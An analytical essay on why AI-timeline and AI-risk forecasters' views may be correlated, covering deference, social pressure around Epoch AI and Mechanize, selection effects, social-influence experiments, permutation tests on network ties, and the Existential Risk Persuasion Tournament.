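In *Why should I have opinions about AI timelines* (2026), a LessWrong user described having deferred too much to forecasters. The user had seen little chance of improving on Kokotajlo or Cotra, who had spent thousands more hours on the subject, and had found no good way to choose between them. Only half joking, the user had considered assigning a forecaster to each face of a die, rolling it and planning a career around the result.

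The case for deferring to experts is that they know things others don't, that combined forecasts tend to beat individual ones, and that people who know little about a subject are bad at judging their own reasoning about it. The case against is that experts on AI timelines disagree with each other, the field may be too new to have real expertise, and past experts have sometimes agreed on something badly wrong. The user also pointed out that choosing an expert is itself a judgement, such as whether to rely on superforecasters' track records or on the inside information of AI company heads.

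The user eventually decided that people should defer to experts, but only after studying the arguments well enough to know why the experts hold their views. Otherwise people can't update when new evidence appears, and surveys and prediction markets lose the independent judgments that make them useful.

Choosing a forecaster by rolling the die would narrow a community's range of views less than having everyone follow the most famous one. If thousands of people rolled it, about a sixth would follow each of the six forecasters, and the community would disagree about as much as the forecasters do. But it would still have only six different forecasts, however many people reported one.

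### Exchange of arguments

Forecasters who meet often can also make more similar forecasts because they hear each other's reasons. People who build shared offices and hold conferences presumably hope for this exchange of reasons, which can also improve the forecasts.

In a small example from the discussion under Clarke's 2022 post, one commenter who had built a model of AI progress argued that Cotra's approach would have greatly overestimated the computing power needed for earlier achievements, such as matching the vision of primates. Another replied that Cotra's model was by many measures the best publicly available, but agreed that it overestimated the computing power needed by orders of magnitude. Lower requirements would mean an earlier date for advanced AI, so anyone convinced by this would have had a reason to move away from Cotra's forecast.

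The two commenters agreed on this point, but their conversation may not be the reason, since the second had already made a similar argument elsewhere. Readers who changed their minds may have been persuaded by the argument or by the reputation of the person making it. They might not know which, because people tend to examine an argument less critically when it comes from someone they admire.

In *aog's Shortform*, the LessWrong user aog called views on AGI "suspiciously correlated", as if they had spread more through social networks and popular writing than through independent reasoning. But aog did not want everyone to think alone, because aog thought most people can't develop a useful worldview by themselves. aog thought new worldviews often come from an intellectual scene, in which a few thinkers produce ideas that a wider group develops, and praised Epoch AI for creating its own culture.

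Contact could therefore make forecasts more alike within each group and more varied across the field. Clarke similarly noted in a footnote that it may be useful for different groups to do serious work under different assumptions about timelines. Whether contact has this effect depends on how separate the groups are, and people with roles in several groups, such as Cotra and Kokotajlo, make them less separate.

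### The social cost of dissent

People may also hide their views if they could lose friends, jobs or funding by disagreeing. A 2025 dispute over Epoch AI is the best-documented example of such pressure around the six groups, although it was about a company and not a forecast.

On 17 April 2025 Matthew Barnett, Tamay Besiroglu and Ege Erdil launched Mechanize, a startup to build simulated workplaces, tests and training data to help AI automate people's jobs. In *Announcing Mechanize, Inc* (2025), they wrote that automating all labour could lead to vast abundance and that they wanted this to happen as soon as possible. Barnett had already left Epoch AI, and the other two planned to stay about another month, according to the Fortune article *A tech founder is getting skewered online* (Dyos, 2025). Holly Elmore, who leads the campaign group PauseAI US, called Besiroglu a traitor. Others questioned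 whether Epoch AI's research had been helping AI companies all along.

The argument over hiring began the next day in *Chris Leong's Quick takes*, a thread Leong had started on the EA Forum in 2019. Leong thought forecasting organisations should be more careful about whom they hire. He accepted that they benefit from a range of views, but argued that this only works if people who worry less about AI don't use what they learn to speed up its development. If they did, he argued, other people would stop sharing information with forecasters, and donors concerned about AI risk would have less reason to fund them. He added that a responsible person could be worth hiring even if their views were the opposite of his.

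In a parallel discussion on LessWrong, some people wanted a professional norm about how forecasters may use knowledge from their jobs, like those for doctors and lawyers. Opponents thought it would be hard to enforce, and asked whether people who had left OpenAI over safety concerns would have to use their knowledge only in ways OpenAI approved of. An Epoch AI employee thought that Leong's attitude would create "an intellectual bubble", and that it would be bad for the AI safety community to rely only on forecasts from its own committed members. Epoch AI's director, Jaime Sevilla, said that its staff held varied views and that this helped them work out what would happen.

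Barnett defended the company on Leong's thread. He argued that faster AI progress would benefit people alive today through better medicine and economic growth, and he saw no predictable long-term harm big enough to cancel out those gains. When his comment had a negative score, Leong asked readers to use the "disagree" button instead of voting it down. Leong found the comment unpersuasive but thought it deserved a hearing. Derek Shiller, another participant, worried about pressure in the opposite direction. He thought that if people who are optimistic about AI can easily make money from that optimism, they have a financial reason not to change their minds.

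A forecasting group can lose access to useful information if its sources don't trust its staff. But it would be hard to screen applicants for how they might use their knowledge without also favouring people who are worried about AI. Those people may have shorter timelines. Erdil, for instance, has argued that AGI is several decades away, so a group that screened out people like him could lose some of its longest timelines.

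The dispute is only weak evidence that people are penalized for dissenting about timelines. The critics objected to a company that might accelerate AI, and Erdil had published his late timelines while Epoch AI employed him. The backlash also didn't cut Epoch AI off from its main funder. Epoch AI's list of funders dates the largest grant from that funder to October 2026. Still, a junior researcher who saw former allies turn on colleagues might say less about their own doubts.

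In February 2026 Leong called for a competitor to Epoch AI, partly because he trusted some of its more subjective work less after the dispute. He didn't think the competitor's staff would need to agree with each other. JoshYou, replying for Epoch AI's side, welcomed more competition and listed several organisations whose research already overlapped substantially with Epoch AI's, including METR and the AI Futures Project. A new organisation would provide a separate opinion only if it didn't recruit from the same small circle.

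### Selection

Selection can make a group agree even if nobody in it changes their mind. Suppose 500 people expect AGI within 20 years and another 500 expect it later. If 4% of the first group become AI forecasters, because the subject seems urgent to them, and 1% of the second group do, there will be 25 forecasters. Twenty of them, or 80%, will expect AGI within 20 years, compared with half of the whole population.

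In *Selection bias from optimistic experts*, AI Impacts argues that something similar happens among AI researchers. People who expect fast progress are more likely to enter the field, it argues, and those who think human-level AI is feasible soon are more likely to work on AGI in particular. In a collection of past predictions, the median date given by AGI researchers was about two decades earlier than the median for other AI researchers. Futurists gave slightly earlier dates than the AGI researchers, and the remaining people outside AI gave later dates than the AI researchers, but both of these groups were small.

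The gap could also exist because AGI researchers know something that others don't. AI Impacts acknowledged that it could not rule this out, and treated the gap as roughly the most that selection could explain. The sample was also small, with only 13 statements from AGI researchers and 16 from other AI researchers since 2000.

Selection should matter less when forecasters follow an explicit procedure that others can check. But forecasters who extend METR's trend still have to choose a threshold and a doubling time, and people who already expected early AGI when they joined the field may choose differently from those who did not.

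### Does contact make forecasts less accurate?

Forecasts can become more alike without becoming less accurate. The best-known experiment on the question nevertheless gives reason to worry. Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011) had people answer factual questions and let some of them revise their answers after learning what others had said. With 144 participants, even mild social influence was enough to undermine the usual advantage of averaging many people's estimates, according to *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*. The experiment found three effects:

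- The estimates became less varied, but the group as a whole became no more accurate.
- The true answer ended up nearer the edge of the range of estimates.
- People became more confident, although their answers were no better.

An invented example illustrates the first two effects. Three people forecast that an event will happen in 2030, 2040 and 2080, and it happens in 2040. Before then, they learn that their average forecast is 2050, and each moves halfway towards it, to 2040, 2045 and 2065. The average is still 2050, ten years late. The true date was inside the range of forecasts and is now at its lower end, and the median has moved from the correct year, 2040, to 2045.

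But the three people did better individually, with errors that totalled 50 years before they heard the average and 30 years afterwards. Influence can therefore help each forecaster while making the range of their answers a worse guide to the uncertainty.

Later research has found that social influence can help or harm a group's estimates. *Effects of Social Influence on the Wisdom of Crowds* (2012) uses a mathematical model that reproduces the earlier results. It concludes that it makes no sense to ask whether social influence is good or bad in general, because the answer depends on how varied and how accurate the group is to begin with. A later paper, *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, reviews several experiments in which influence significantly improved the estimates of groups and individuals, and others in which it led to herding.

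A much larger experiment also had mixed results. For *Studying the "Wisdom of Crowds" at Scale*, Simoiu and colleagues collected more than 500,000 answers to 1,000 questions on 50 topics and tested several kinds of social influence. According to *Communication speeds up but impairs the consensus decision*, they found that communication made crowds more accurate in some cases and less accurate in others, where people followed the herd.

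None of these experiments closely resembles forecasting AGI. The participants mostly gave quick answers to questions that already had an answer, whereas AI forecasters can spend months on their reasoning and argue over it for years. The extra time could help them discard bad arguments, but it also gives them longer to converge, and they can't check whether they are converging on the truth because the answer isn't known yet. Forecasting tournaments are more similar to AGI forecasting, and in at least one large tournament on AI risk, long discussion did little to narrow the differences between participants' forecasts.

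### Forecasters who ask the same AI models

Forecasts can now also become more alike when forecasters consult the same language models. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro to forecast 568 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus whose outcomes were already known. The three models come from different companies, but the average correlation between their errors was 0.77, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. Excluding questions whose answers the models had probably seen in training barely changed the correlation.

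If $n$ forecasters' errors are equally large and each pair has a correlation of $r$, the effective number of forecasters is

$$\frac{n}{1+(n-1)r}$$

Three models with a correlation of 0.77 are therefore worth about 1.2 independent ones. Spiro cites typical correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters, and at 0.2, three people would be worth about 2.1 independent ones.

Some of the 0.77 correlation between the models' errors may reflect questions that were hard to predict, rather than shared biases. If two forecasters gave every yes-or-no question a probability of 50%, their errors would be perfectly correlated, because they would make the same error on every question.

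Spiro also looked for signs that the models had influenced people, using 179 questions that were open before and after ChatGPT's launch in November 2022. Metaculus's combined forecasts moved towards the models' answers, but they also moved towards what eventually happened. After accounting for this, Spiro found no statistically significant sign of the models' influence. The study had only about a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size it estimated.

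The timing makes the result even less informative about forecasters today. Spiro compared forecasts from before November 2022 with the first ones recorded after 1 February 2023, when ChatGPT had been available for only two months. The models in the study came out later, so the forecasters could not have consulted them. Those models were also much less accurate than the Metaculus community, so good forecasters had little reason to copy them. As models improve, forecasters have more reason to use them, and two people who live in different cities and have never met could get the same mistaken argument from the same model.

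## How can one test whether ties predict shared views?

The basic test compares pairs of forecasters who have a tie with pairs who don't. If ties predict shared views, the tied pairs' forecasts should be closer together, by more than chance would usually explain. The test can't identify the cause, because selection, influence and shared input can all produce the same pattern. To separate these causes, a researcher needs forecasts from before and after the tie formed, or an experiment.

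### The pair test

The test has five steps:

1. List forecasters who answered the same question, with the same definition, at about the same date.
2. Score each pair's ties as they stood before the forecasts. The simplest score is 1 for a shared employer and 0 for none, and a finer one could add points for an office or a joint paper. Whoever does the scoring should not see the forecasts, because it is easy to find a tie between two people who are known to agree.
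3. Measure the gap between the two forecasts in each pair.
4. Subtract the mean gap of the tied pairs from the mean gap of the untied pairs.
5. Shuffle the names. Leave the ties as they are, deal the forecasts out to the people at random and repeat step 4. After several thousand shuffles, count how often the difference was at least as large as the real one.

If forecaster $i$'s median is $T_i$ years away, the gap in step 3 is

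$$\text{gap}_{ij} = \left|\ln T_i - \ln T_j\right|$$

Taking logarithms makes the gap depend on the ratio between two waiting times. Two people who expect AGI in 4 and 5 years have a gap of 0.22, and so do two people who expect it in 20 and 25 years, because in each pair one person expects to wait 25% longer than the other. Measured in years, the second pair's gap would be five times as large.

All waiting times have to start from the same date. Medians of 2030 and 2031 are 4 and 5 years away at the start of 2026, but 1 and 2 years away at the start of 2029, so the gap would grow from 0.22 to 0.69 without anyone changing their mind. The formula also fails for people who think AGI will probably never arrive, because they have no median. Leaving them out would remove some of the most unusual views, so it may be better to compare everyone's probability of AGI by a fixed year.

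Suppose that four people have medians of 4, 5, 20 and 25 years. The first two work together, and so do the last two. The mean gap between the natural logs of their medians is 0.22 for the two tied pairs and 1.61 for the four untied ones. A gap of 1.61 means that one person expects to wait five times as long as the other, so the ties seem to matter a great deal.

But there are only three ways to divide four people into two couples:

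| Who works together | Mean gap, tied pairs | Mean gap, untied pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 4 with 5, and 20 with 25 (the real case) | 0.22 | 1.61 |
| 4 with 20, and 5 with 25 | 1.61 | 0.92 |
| 4 with 25, and 5 with 20 | 1.61 | 0.92 |

Four people can be paired into couples in three ways, and shuffling the names produces each equally often, so chance alone gives the real pairing one time in three. No set of forecasts from two couples could lower that probability. With three couples there are 15 possible pairings, and one in 15 still misses the usual standard of one in 20. Four couples allow 105 pairings, but the same eight people split between two offices of four would allow only 35 arrangements. Real forecasts are also much less tidy than these, so a useful test would probably need dozens of people.

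### Why pairs are not independent observations

Four forecasts determine all six pairwise gaps in the example. The gap between 4 and 5 years is 0.22 and the gap between 5 and 20 is 1.39, so the gap between 4 and 20 has to be 1.61. An ordinary t-test that treated the six gaps as separate observations would give the odds of a chance result as about one in 2,000, when the correct figure is one in three.

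The problem remains in larger groups. For example, each of the 62 people on the staff lists of METR, Epoch AI and the AI Futures Project belongs to 61 pairs. If someone with no ties had an extremely late median, that one forecast would add 61 large gaps to the untied pairs and make ties appear to go with agreement. Shuffling accounts for this by giving the extreme forecast to a different person each time, which shows how large a difference it can create by chance.

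Statisticians call this kind of shuffle a quadratic assignment procedure. It keeps the structure of the network intact and breaks only the link between the network and the other variable, as *Statistical Inference in Political Networks Research* (2017) explains. *Permutation tests for Poisson network regression* (2026) traces the idea to a 1967 paper by Mantel.

Shuffling becomes less reliable when several kinds of tie overlap. People who share an employer usually share a city too, so a researcher might use regression to estimate the effect of each. *Permutation tests for Poisson network regression* cites earlier work which found that raw coefficients can mislead here. Dividing each coefficient by its standard error before comparing it with the shuffled results largely solves the problem.

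A researcher should also choose the kind of tie in advance. If eight kinds were tested separately and none of them mattered, there would still be about a one-in-three chance of at least one "significant" result at the 5% level, assuming the tests were independent.

### Economists at the same university

Economists are reputed to belong to rival schools of thought, with free-market economists at universities such as Chicago and more interventionist ones at universities such as Harvard and MIT. *Views among Economists* (Gordon and Dahl, 2013) looked for these schools in a panel of 41 prominent economists from seven leading American departments. The University of Chicago's business school regularly asks the panel whether they agree with statements about economic policy, and the paper used their answers to 80 questions.

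For each of the 820 pairs, they calculated how closely the two people's answers correlated, after allowing for how the whole panel tended to answer each question. The average correlation was 0.083. They then estimated how much the correlation rose when the two people had something in common.

| What the two economists shared | Change in correlation | t-statistic |
|---|---|---|
| Current university | 0.008 | 0.45 |
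| PhD programme | 0.008 | 0.57 |
| Field of expertise | 0.038 | 2.30 |
| Work in Washington for the same party | About 0.07 | 1.84 |

By convention, a t-statistic of about 2 or more counts as evidence of an effect. Sharing a university therefore had no detectable effect, while sharing a field did. The estimate for universities was not very precise, though, with a margin of error, calculated from its t-statistic, that runs up to about 0.04, or half of the average correlation. All the estimates may also be less precise than they look, because the t-statistics come from an ordinary regression without shuffling.

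Van Gunten, Martin and Teplitskiy (2016), in *Consensus, Polarization, and Alignment in the Economics Profession*, came to a different conclusion about the same panel, which by then had 51 members and nearly 200 questions. They first looked for answers that tended to go together. The main pattern was a scale from support for government intervention to support for free markets, which explained 10% to 12% of the variation. When they shuffled the answers 1,000 times, no shuffle produced a pattern as strong.

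They then compared pairs drawn from 47 of the economists, measuring the absolute difference between two people's positions on this scale and calculating p-values by shuffling names. Pairs with more coauthors in common were closer together (p = 0.009 with all the controls). In their model, two economists who share a tenth of their combined coauthors are about 0.4 points closer than two who share none. Pairs with one economist from a free-market department (Chicago, Stanford or Yale) and one from the other four departments were 0.67 points further apart than other pairs. The coauthor result depends partly on the controls. Without the control for how often people wrote with other panel members, it was not significant in a two-sided test.

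The two studies differ mainly in how they measured views. Gordon and Dahl counted every question, including many on which economists hardly disagree. On 30% of the questions in the later data, nobody opposed the most common answer. Van Gunten and colleagues focused on the questions that divided people, and grouped departments into two camps. In a test of AI forecasters, averaging across all the questions could likewise hide the effect of working together, for example if colleagues agreed with each other about AGI but everyone agreed about next year's benchmark scores.

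The composition of the panel also affected the results. In the later study, economists with more expertise in common had less similar views, the reverse of what Gordon and Dahl found. Van Gunten and colleagues suspect that the organisers deliberately chose people from opposite sides of each field. Recruiting forecasters for a balanced debate would create the same problem for a pair test.

Economists' views were associated with where they worked but not with where they had trained. If departments shaped people's views through teaching, graduates of different departments should have held different views. Van Gunten and colleagues therefore think that selection explains at least part of the pattern, because economists hire and write with people who already agree with them. They add that working together may then strengthen those views, but they did not try to separate the two effects.

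### Why selection, influence and shared input look alike

Shalizi and Thomas (2010), in *Homophily and Contagion Are Generically Confounded in Observational Social Network Studies*, start from a question parents ask: if your friend jumped off a bridge, would you jump too? Two friends might both jump for different reasons. One might inspire the other. They might be friends because they both like jumping off bridges, or because they met through a love of roller coasters that comes from the same taste for thrills. Or they might both be on a bridge that is collapsing. Stopping one friend from jumping would affect the other only if there was influence between them.

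AI forecasters with ties to each other may hold similar views because they share an input, such as a new METR result that everyone reads. *Challenges to estimating contagion effects from observational data* (2017) treats this kind of shared environment as one of the two main obstacles to measuring influence in social networks. The other is that similar people form ties, and the paper describes both as nearly universal.

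It might seem that dates would solve the problem. If Carla's forecast this year predicts her colleague Dev's forecast next year, perhaps she influenced him. Shalizi and Thomas show why this doesn't follow:

- Carla's forecast is a clue to her general outlook on technology, which nobody has recorded.
- People with similar outlooks are more likely to become colleagues, so her outlook is a clue to Dev's.
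- Dev's outlook affects his next forecast.

Carla's forecast can therefore predict Dev's even if they have never discussed AI. Controlling for Dev's earlier forecast doesn't solve the problem, because one forecast reflects only part of his outlook. Shalizi and Thomas prove that, without strong assumptions, no analysis of such data can separate influence from selection on an unmeasured trait.

Shalizi and Thomas also tested a popular argument for influence and found that the pattern it relies on can appear without any influence. If Carla names Dev as a friend but he doesn't name her, the argument goes, he should affect her more than she affects him, so a stronger statistical link in that direction is evidence of influence. They simulated a network of 400 people who had no influence on each other, where a hidden trait determined both how people changed and whom they befriended. The lopsided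 pattern still appeared in about 77% of 5,000 runs, when chance would have given about half. It would be a similar mistake to conclude that a famous AI forecaster must be influencing readers because the link between their forecasts runs mostly one way.

The opposite mistake is also possible. In another simulation, each person had a fixed trait and made an initial choice at random. People mostly knew others with the same trait, and kept copying the choices of people they knew. Eventually the trait predicted people's choices, although it had never affected them, and in one run the association later reversed. Economists and computer scientists could similarly end up with different timelines only because each group copied its own colleagues. An observer might then wrongly conclude that training in economics makes people expect slower progress.

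One solution is to measure the hidden trait. According to Shalizi and Thomas, it is enough to observe either the parts of the trait that affect people's views or the parts that affect who forms a tie with whom. For forecasters, these parts might include their field, their earlier forecasts and their reasons for taking a job. But a researcher can never be sure the list is complete.

### Designs that can separate them

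Better designs look for situations in which the three explanations predict different things.

| Situation | Selection alone | Influence alone | Shared input alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before two people form a tie | Their forecasts are already close | Their forecasts are no closer than other people's | Their forecasts are close if they use the same data |
| Someone joins a new employer | No move towards the new colleagues | A gradual move towards them | A move only if the person starts using different data |
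| A new dataset comes out | Similar people may react alike | People with ties change together, perhaps after talking | Everyone who uses it changes, with or without ties |
| A lottery puts people in groups | No extra agreement within groups | Members of each group become more alike | No extra agreement if all the groups see the same data |

Suppose Emma, whose median forecast is 20 years, changes employer and joins a group whose median is 5. A year later, her median is 10 and the group's is still 5, so the gap between the natural logs of the two medians has fallen from 1.39 to 0.69. Some of that fall may be due to news that everyone saw. If similar forecasters who did not change jobs went from 20 years to 16, their gap with the group fell to 1.16. The remaining 0.47 of Emma's fall is a rough estimate of the new job's effect on her forecast.

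This estimate would be too high if Emma had already been changing her mind and took the job for that reason. At least two forecasts from before the move would help show whether her views were already shifting towards the group's. Few people have moved between the six groups, so a study would also have to include people who joined from elsewhere.

Researchers can also compare current staff with future colleagues. Shalizi and Thomas describe a method of finding a third person who is as similar to someone as their associate is, but who could not have influenced them. A forecaster who will join METR next year has probably passed through much the same selection as the current staff, but has had less contact with them. If future staff already agree with current staff as closely as current staff agree with each other, influence explains little of the agreement.

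Random assignment is the most reliable design, because it stops people who already agree from choosing each other. An office that hosts visiting researchers could assign desks at random and ask for private forecasts on arrival and again after three months. If neighbours' forecasts became closer to each other than to those of people across the room, contact would be the likely cause. However, the experiment would measure only the effect of sitting near a stranger, and a close friend or trusted colleague may have much more influence.

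### Fund managers in the same city and neighbourhood

Studies of mutual fund managers, who invest savers' money, show how better research designs can rule out rival explanations. These managers report their holdings regularly, so researchers can follow thousands of decisions instead of one forecast per person.

Hong, Kubik and Stein (2005), in *Thy Neighbor's Portfolio*, studied how funds traded 2,000 large stocks in 1997 and 1998. They compared each fund with funds from other companies in the same city, which removed the effect of sharing an employer. When the other funds in a city raised a stock's share of their portfolios by 1 percentage point, a local manager raised it by 0.13 points more than a manager elsewhere did. For example, if other Boston funds raised Intel from 1% to 2% of their portfolios, a typical manager at Boston-based Fidelity would go from 1% to about 1.13%.

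The effect is larger than it may sound, because funds hold so many stocks that the average holding was only 0.035% of a portfolio. Unusually strong local enthusiasm for a stock (two standard deviations) would raise a manager's holding by about 40% of that average. The effect went in the expected direction in all 15 cities, which would happen about three times in 100,000 if each city were a coin flip.

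Hong and colleagues considered several explanations besides conversation. Managers might all prefer local companies, but leaving those companies out hardly changed the result. Executives might visit a city and brief its fund managers privately, but the effect was similar before and after 2000, when American regulators required companies to disclose important information to everyone at once. The researchers could not rule out that managers in the same city were reading the same newspaper, which would be a shared input.

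Pool, Stoffman and Yonker (2015), in *The People in Your Neighborhood*, compared managers within the same city to address that problem. They used public records to find where managers lived, and counted two as neighbours only if their homes were very close together. Managers in the same city read the same newspapers and receive the same corporate visitors whether or not they are neighbours, so these shared sources could not explain a difference between neighbours and other managers.

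The portfolios of fund managers who were neighbours overlapped 12% more than those of managers who lived elsewhere in the same city, after allowing for investment style and employer. For funds with a single manager, the figure was 28%. The effect of being neighbours was about five times as large as that of working in the same city, but only about a quarter as large as that of working for the same fund company, where managers share analysts. The neighbour effect probably understates the effect of friendship, since many neighbours never meet. If only half of neighbours knew each other, the true effect would be twice as large.

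In a summary of their research published by the London School of Economics, Pool and colleagues say that managers' portfolios became more similar only after the managers became neighbours. This is good evidence of influence, because if managers had simply chosen neighbourhoods where people shared their tastes, their portfolios would have been similar earlier. The trades that neighbours had in common also earned higher returns than their other trades, so the managers seem to have passed on useful information.

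The results suggest that "same city" is too broad a category for AI forecasters as well. A pair test that compared Berkeley with everywhere else would group housemates and close colleagues with people who have never met, and might find only a small effect. But it would be wrong to copy Pool and colleagues' use of home addresses. Their data covered just over 2,000 managers, whereas results for a few dozen forecasters could expose where particular people live.

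Pool and colleagues cite a 2001 study by Sacerdote, which found that college roommates assigned by lottery strongly affected each other's educational outcomes. Education differs greatly from forecasting, but the finding weakens the argument that selection always explains similarities between people who live together.

### How many independent forecasters?

Even if ties do make forecasts more alike, anyone who wants to average them needs to know how much information is lost. If $n$ forecasters' errors each have variance $\sigma^2$ and the correlation between any two is $r$, the variance of their average error is

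$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\left(1+(n-1)r\right)$$

The average of $m$ independent forecasts would have variance $\sigma^2/m$. Setting this equal to the variance for $n$ correlated forecasters gives the effective number of forecasters, $m = n/(1+(n-1)r)$. The same formula applied to the AI models in Spiro's study.

Twenty forecasters with a correlation of $r = 0.3$ are worth about three independent ones. Recruiting more would hardly help, because the effective number cannot exceed $1/r$, or 3.3 in this case. In *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, Clemen and Winkler (1985) studied such limits more generally and called them "remarkably low".

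The formula also works when correlations vary from pair to pair, as long as $r$ is their average and everyone's errors are equally large. One can therefore use it to estimate how much ties change the effective number of forecasters. Suppose that 20 forecasters work in four offices of five, and that the correlation is 0.6 between colleagues and 0.1 between everyone else. Only 40 of the 190 pairs are colleagues, but they raise the average correlation to about 0.2, which gives an effective number of about four. If the correlation between colleagues were also 0.1, the effective number would be about seven.

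Researchers can measure these correlations easily when AI models act as judges, because the correct answers are known. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine models had an average error correlation of 0.39, which made them equivalent to 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on about 5% of the items, although independent judges would almost never have failed together. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that ten models were equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges, even when unanimous. Different models shared many mistakes, with an average error correlation of 0.24, but the correlation rose to between 0.36 and 0.39 for two models that differed only in the random seed used for training.

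People who have no ties can also reach similar views. Broomell and Budescu (2009), in *Why Are Experts Correlated?*, built a model of why judges agree and found that correlation between the pieces of evidence was central. For example, one forecaster might follow AI companies' revenue and another benchmark scores. If both measures have risen together for years, the two forecasters may predict similar dates without sharing data or ever speaking to each other.

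#### Similar views and similar errors

The $r$ in the formula is the correlation between errors, and it can be very different from the correlation between forecasts. In this invented example, two people forecast an AI model's scores on three tests:

| | Test 1 | Test 2 | Test 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual score | 20% | 50% | 90% |
| Carla's forecast | 25% | 45% | 95% |
| Dev's forecast | 15% | 55% | 95% |
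| Carla's error | +5 | −5 | +5 |
| Dev's error | −5 | +5 | +5 |

Carla's and Dev's forecasts have a correlation of 0.97 because both people know which tests are hard. But their errors have a correlation of −0.5, and averaging the two forecasts cancels the errors on the first two tests. Someone who put 0.97 into the formula would conclude that Dev's forecasts add almost nothing to Carla's, when they help a great deal.

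People who disagree can also make similar errors. If one forecaster says 2035, another says 2050 and AGI arrives in 2030, both forecasts will have been too late. Errors in AGI timelines can't be measured yet because the outcome is unknown, so a pair test can detect shared views but can't provide the $r$ in the formula.

Short-run questions partly avoid this problem. A researcher could take people who forecast many of the same questions, all since resolved, and correlate the errors of each pair. Shuffling the names would then test whether errors are more correlated between tied pairs than chance would explain. Errors that everyone made, such as underestimating AI companies' revenue in 2025, would not count as an effect of ties, but they would still reduce the effective number of independent forecasters.

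## Do forecasters inside the network differ from those outside it?

People with more ties to the effective altruism community have forecast much greater long-run danger from AI than outsiders have. They have differed less from outsiders about what AI would do within a few years. The evidence is indirect, because the main comparisons sort people by kind of expertise, profession or who recommended them for a study, rather than by their ties to the six groups. Researchers have also asked about catastrophe more often than about timelines.

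### Experts and superforecasters in 2022

The largest comparison comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants were superforecasters and experts on threats such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics. The institute has reported the split inconsistently, as 80 superforecasters and 89 experts but, in one EA Forum post, as the reverse.

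About 42% of the experts and 9% of the superforecasters said they had attended an effective altruism meetup, according to a passage from the tournament's report quoted in a reader's comment on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*. The difference reflects how the institute found its experts. It wrote to people at universities, companies and think tanks, and asked its professional contacts to pass the invitation on. Its research director, Ezra Karger, called the result a convenience sample in an interview with Rodriguez and Harris (2024), *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. He said that some of the experts had closer links to effective altruism and that they may have been younger than people generally expect experts to be.

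| Median forecast | Experts on the subject | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| AI kills at least 10% of people within five years, by 2100 | 12% | 2.13% |
| AI causes human extinction by 2100 | 3% | 0.38% |
| Nuclear war causes human extinction by 2100 | 0.55% | 0.074% |
| AGI by 2030, as the tournament defined it | 9% | 1% |
| Year in which an AI first wins gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad | 2030 | 2035 |

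*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, gives the medians for AI catastrophe, AI extinction and the Olympiad. The nuclear medians come from the discussion under the announcement, and the AGI forecasts come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

Meetup attendance could explain part of the gap in forecasts of AI extinction. Suppose that, regardless of expertise, people who had attended a meetup put the risk at 6% on average and everyone else put it at 0.5%. A group in which 42% had attended would then average 2.8%, and a group in which 9% had attended would average 1.0%.

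But there is a limit to how much of the gap attendance could explain. Even if everyone who had never attended put the risk at zero, the experts' average would be only 4.7 times the superforecasters' (42 divided by 9), whereas the AI experts' median was about eight times the superforecasters'. This argument is rough because medians don't combine the way averages do, and because the 42% covers experts on every subject. The share among AI experts may have been higher. Comparing attendees with non-attendees among the AI experts alone would be more informative, but the institute's announcement doesn't include that comparison.

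Experts put the risk of extinction from nuclear war at about seven times the superforecasters' figure, which is close to the ratio for AI. The gap on AI is much wider in percentage points, but only because both groups thought AI more dangerous. If the experts had mainly been repeating what they heard in the EA community, their nuclear forecasts should have been low. The philosopher Toby Ord, whose estimates are well known there, put the risk of existential catastrophe from nuclear war over a century at only 0.1%.

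Participants who gave high forecasts for AI also tended to give high ones for pandemics and nuclear war. Part of the gap may therefore come from a general sense of how fragile the world is, which people could have acquired before they met anyone in the network.

Later timelines explain only some of the superforecasters' lower estimates. When the institute asked them to assume that AGI would arrive by 2070, they more than quadrupled their forecasts of extinction by 2100, according to *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines*. Four times their original 0.38% is about 1.5%, half of what the AI experts forecast without that assumption. People who share a timeline can disagree greatly about the danger, so a study of risk forecasts can't replace a study of timelines.

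### Four months of argument

The tournament also tested how contact between participants affected their forecasts. Participants first forecast alone, then worked in teams where they could read and dispute each other's reasons, and the institute paid bonuses for persuasive arguments. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither side had materially changed the other's views after four months.

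This counts against the simplest theory of influence, in which people drift towards whomever they talk to. It is much weaker evidence about the influence of friends and colleagues, because the participants were arguing with strangers who disagreed with them, mostly in writing. One later recalled a team of about a dozen mostly anonymous usernames, where feedback often took more than a week. Another said good conversations had changed their mind before, but perhaps never in a comment thread.

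About 51% of the experts dropped out of the tournament, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. Karger thought this was a big problem for measuring how much people had changed their forecasts, although he suspected that those who left would not have changed theirs much anyway.

Karger and colleagues think participants looked for evidence that confirmed what they already believed, which is easier when nobody will learn the answer for decades. They also found that the people most worried about AI overestimated how worried others were. People might make that mistake if most of their friends shared their concern. One participant, Peter McCluskey, wrote that after so much time on LessWrong he had "mostly forgot the existence of smart people" who dismissed recent progress in AI as hype. He said this left him unprepared to argue with them.

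### Two groups chosen for their disagreement

In April and May 2023 the institute tried again with 22 people and a single subject. The 11 "skeptics" were nine superforecasters and two experts from the tournament, all of whom had put the risk of extinction from AI below 1%. The institute sought 11 "concerned" participants who would put the risk of existential catastrophe above 10%. It began with recommendations from Open Philanthropy's staff, then searched more widely among AI safety researchers and generalists, including people from Epoch AI and Rethink Priorities.

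The concerned group is the closest thing to a sample of the network in any of these studies, but the institute chose its members partly for their opinions. An Epoch AI researcher who put the risk at 2% would not have qualified, and neither would a superforecaster who put it at 5%. The size of the gap between the two groups therefore comes mostly from the study's design, and whether and how the gap changed is more interesting.

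The network was also involved in the study itself. Open Philanthropy funded it, the skeptics' preparatory reading included a series of essays by Holden Karnofsky, and Karnofsky, Eli Lifland and Jaime Sevilla commented on the report.

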